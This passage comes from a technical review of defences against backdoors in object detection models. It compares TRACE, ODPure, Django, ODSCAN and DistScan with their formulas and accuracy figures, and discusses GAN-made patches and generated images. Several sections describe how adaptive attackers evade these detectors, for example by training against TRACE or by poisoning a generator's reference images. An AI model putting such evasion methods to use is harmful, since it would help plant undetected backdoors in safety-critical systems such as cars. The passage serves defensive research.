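| Regional misclassification | 12.4% | 10.4% |
| Object disappearance | 15.4% | 10.0% |

Crowded scenes would probably cause more false alarms, because a single unusual box is enough to flag an image. If each clean box had an independent 5% chance of falling outside the limits, the false alarm rate would be about 10% for images with two boxes and about 40% for images with ten.

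### TRACE

In *Test-Time Backdoor Detection for Object Detection Models*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) object that Detector Cleanse assumes the defender knows how the attack works. Their alternative, TRACE, needs only the detector's output and some public images. It has two parts, a background test and a stop-sign test.

The background test relies on detectors using an object's surroundings as well as the object itself. In one example, the detector recognised a banana largely from the green plants around it. The test faintly blends about 30 different backgrounds into the image, one at a time, and measures how much the detector's confidence in each detected object varies. Its confidence in a false person created by a trigger stays nearly the same, because the detector has learned to respond to the trigger's pattern in any scene.

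Some harmless objects are just as stable. Stop signs, for example, all look alike, so a detector can recognise them without context. The program therefore compares each object with a reference picture of its class and ignores those that match.

A trigger that hides a person leaves no box for the background test to measure, so the program looks for it by pasting stop signs at random positions. On a clean image, the detector finds the signs almost anywhere. If a hiding trigger is present, signs near it also lose confidence, and a sign that covers the trigger can make the hidden person reappear. TRACE combines the two tests into one score:

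$$\text{score}(x)=\sigma(V_{\text{sign}})-\sigma(V_{\text{background}})$$

Here *V*_sign measures how unstable the detections are as the signs move, *V*_background is the lowest variance of any object in the background test, and *σ* is the sigmoid function. A high score indicates a trigger.

The table gives the average AUROC over seven backdoor attacks.

| Images | Detector | TRACE | Detector Cleanse |
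|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | YOLOv5 | 0.900 | 0.657 |
| COCO | Faster R-CNN | 0.849 | 0.633 |
| COCO | DETR | 0.824 | 0.635 |
| VOC | YOLOv5 | 0.895 | 0.649 |
| VOC | DETR | 0.818 | 0.628 |
| Synthesized Traffic Signs | YOLOv5 | 0.914 | 0.651 |

Detector Cleanse did far worse in Zhang and colleagues' test than in Chan and colleagues' own. Chan and colleagues reported an accuracy of about 90% on a half-poisoned set, which would normally mean an AUROC of about 0.9 or more. Zhang and colleagues were promoting a rival method, but they also tested more attacks and detectors, so the original result may not apply widely.

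Liezenga and colleagues report that AutoDetect slightly outperformed TRACE on global misclassification, with an AUROC of 0.965 against 0.924 on COCO. The comparison isn't direct, because they took TRACE's figure from the earlier paper, which used a different set-up. Unlike TRACE, AutoDetect can also screen images before any detector exists.

TRACE is slow. With the recommended settings, it needs about 80 extra detector runs per image, which would be difficult on live video.

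Zhang and colleagues also tested an adaptive attacker who controls the detector's training and penalises it for responding differently to clean and triggered images under the two tests. They conclude that TRACE resists this attack because an attacker must give up too much to evade it, but their results don't fully support that. One disappearance backdoor still hid objects 75.2% of the time, while TRACE's AUROC fell to 0.576, barely better than guessing. With a much weaker penalty, the backdoor's success rate was 89.3% and TRACE's AUROC was 0.851. Many attackers would accept a somewhat less reliable backdoor if it were almost undetectable.

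### Repairing the image

A car that rejects a suspicious frame still has to decide whether to brake, so *ODPure* (Zeng, Duan and colleagues, 2026) tries to remove the trigger's effect. It makes many copies of the image, damages each with noise, blur or artificial snow, and repairs them with a diffusion model. It then runs the detector on every copy and keeps the boxes that are consistent across the copies.

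This depends on a difference Zeng and colleagues found between triggers and ordinary objects. Blur greatly weakened a chessboard trigger, but changing the contrast barely affected it. Ordinary objects became harder to detect at a similar rate under each kind of damage. Errors caused by a trigger should therefore appear in only some copies, while real objects should appear more consistently.

Against a misclassification attack on COCO, ODPure raised mean average precision (mAP) from 0.4% to 52.0% and lowered the attack success rate (ASR) to 1.5%. A single repaired copy would not be enough, however. In one disappearance attack, blurring lowered ASR to 34.5%, and the repair lowered it only to 30.0%. After the repair, mAP was 51.5%, down from 78.3% before the blur.

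### Searching a detector for its trigger

A buyer may want to know whether a detector has a backdoor before using it at all. The usual method is trigger inversion, which searches for a small patch that makes the detector commit a particular error:

$$\min_{m,p}\ \mathbb{E}_x\Big[L\big(f((1-m)\odot x+m\odot p),\,c\big)\Big]+\beta\lVert m\rVert_1$$

The mask *m* determines where the patch goes, *p* is its pattern, *c* is the class the attacker might want, and *f* is the detector. The last term keeps the patch small. If an exceptionally small patch works, the scanner reports a backdoor.

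*Django* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) found that this search for a trigger works badly on object detectors because they produce so many boxes; SSD outputs 8,732 per image. In one backdoored detector, 84 boxes lay close to the object under attack, but the real trigger changed only about ten of them. The search averages the loss over all 84, so the unaffected boxes dominate the gradient and lead the search away from the trigger. An adapted version of Neural Cleanse, a scanner for classifiers, correctly identified only 58% of the detectors in one collection as clean or backdoored.

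Django gives more weight to boxes that are close to changing:

$$L_k=-\,\text{IoU}_k\;\varphi(p_k^{\gamma};\mu_k,\sigma_k)\,\log p_k$$

where *pₖ* is box *k*'s probability for the attacker's class, IoU*ₖ* is its overlap with the object, *γ* is a fixed exponent and *φ* is a bell curve. The curve initially has its centre at 0.1, and the program adjusts its position and width during the search. Boxes that have already changed lose weight, so the search can concentrate on the others.

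In tests on 168 detectors, Django outperformed six earlier scanners by up to 0.38. Shen and colleagues give this figure as accuracy in one place and as ROC in another. Django needs access to the detector's weights and ten clean images per class. COCO's 80 classes allow 6,320 pairs of a true class and a false one, and testing them all would take a long time, so Django first selects the pairs that seem most likely.

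Several of the same researchers later developed ODSCAN. Patches can fool clean detectors too, as Thys and colleagues showed by hiding people from an ordinary YOLOv2, so finding a working patch doesn't necessarily mean the detector has a backdoor. To distinguish a backdoor from a natural weakness, ODSCAN considers how many images the patch works on and how confident the resulting boxes are.

The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US intelligence research programme, gives results for 594 object detectors, of which 290 had backdoors. ODSCAN's average accuracy was 94%, compared with 61% for the baselines, and it took a few hundred seconds per detector. But if only 1% of detectors had backdoors, and ODSCAN classified 94% of both clean and backdoored detectors correctly, only about one in seven of the detectors it flagged would have a backdoor.

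### Where ODSCAN fails, and what followed

ODSCAN performed much worse on attacks that affect a whole scene. In *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested it on triggers that hide every object, rename every object or fill the image with false boxes. ODSCAN labelled every detector clean, which gave an accuracy of 50% in all 12 settings.

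ODSCAN reportedly failed for two main reasons. It looks for one class turning into another, but scene-wide attacks don't involve a particular pair of classes. It also searches for patches of a single colour, so it couldn't reconstruct a chessboard patch. Increasing the search from 30 to 100 iterations didn't help.

Their own scanner, DistScan, doesn't search for a trigger. It runs the detector on clean images and counts how often each class appears among the candidate boxes, before non-maximum suppression removes the duplicates. In a normal detector, these proportions should resemble those in the training data. DistScan measures the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

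$$\text{JS}(P\,\|\,R)=\tfrac12\text{KL}(P\,\|\,M)+\tfrac12\text{KL}(R\,\|\,M),\qquad M=\tfrac12(P+R)$$

where *P* holds the detector's class proportions, *R* those of the training data, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. Suppose 60% of the training objects are people and 40% are cars. A detector with 58% people and 42% cars has a divergence of about 0.0002. One with 75% and 25% has a divergence of about 0.013, some 60 times as large.

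DistScan averaged 97.0% accuracy on scene-wide attacks. This figure is optimistic because Wang and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the highest accuracy on the same detectors, as they did for rival methods. The minimum confidence for keeping a box also needed careful tuning. For Faster R-CNN on COCO, raising it from 0.0005 to 0.001 lowered accuracy from 95.4% to 67.6%.

In 18 further settings, including three of the BadDet attacks and newer detectors, DistScan had a mean AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.58 for ODSCAN. The other baseline, from *Towards Robust Object Detection* (Zhang and Liang, 2024), reached 0.73. It looks for disagreement between the part of a detector that proposes regions and the part that classifies them, so in the main tests it could examine only Faster R-CNN, not YOLOv5.

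DistScan gives developers a reason to record how many objects of each class their original training data contained. The record has to come from someone trustworthy, because an attacker who supplies both the detector and the class counts could adjust the counts to match the backdoor.

### GAN-made patches and generated images

The patches in these tests were mostly simple. AutoDetect's tests used an abstract pattern, a chessboard and a banana. Detector Cleanse's used a chessboard, and Django's used polygons. None of these came from a GAN, so the results don't show how well the methods would find a GAN-made patch that looks like a dog or flower.

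Such a patch would probably be harder for AutoDetect to detect than a noisy one of the same size. The banana result suggests this, as does the earlier benchmark of NutNet, another autoencoder-based defence, which recovered a much smaller share of the lost AP against GAN patches than against pixel-optimised ones. However, size would help the defender, because a patch covering 20% of a person's 100 × 250 pixel box would be about 71 pixels wide, much larger than the patches AutoDetect missed.

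A picture of a dog could also cause problems for the other methods. ODSCAN's single-colour search couldn't reproduce it. Zeng and colleagues expect their diffusion model to remove triggers because triggers don't look like natural images, but the model might restore a realistic dog along with the rest of the scene.

Synthetic images are a separate difficulty. They don't necessarily defeat TRACE, which had its highest average AUROC on Synthesized Traffic Signs. But TRACE compares a detector's responses to altered versions of one image, so this result may not carry over to AutoDetect, which compares each image with clean ones. A generator may leave odd textures that AutoDetect's autoencoder rebuilds badly, causing false alarms, or produce unusually smooth images that it rebuilds well.

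A developer could allow for this by using clean reference pictures from the same generator. But if an attacker had compromised the generator, as in *Data-Chain Backdoor*, the reference pictures could contain the trigger too, and AutoDetect would then treat it as normal. A different generator would avoid that, but its images might have different artefacts, and the false alarms could return.
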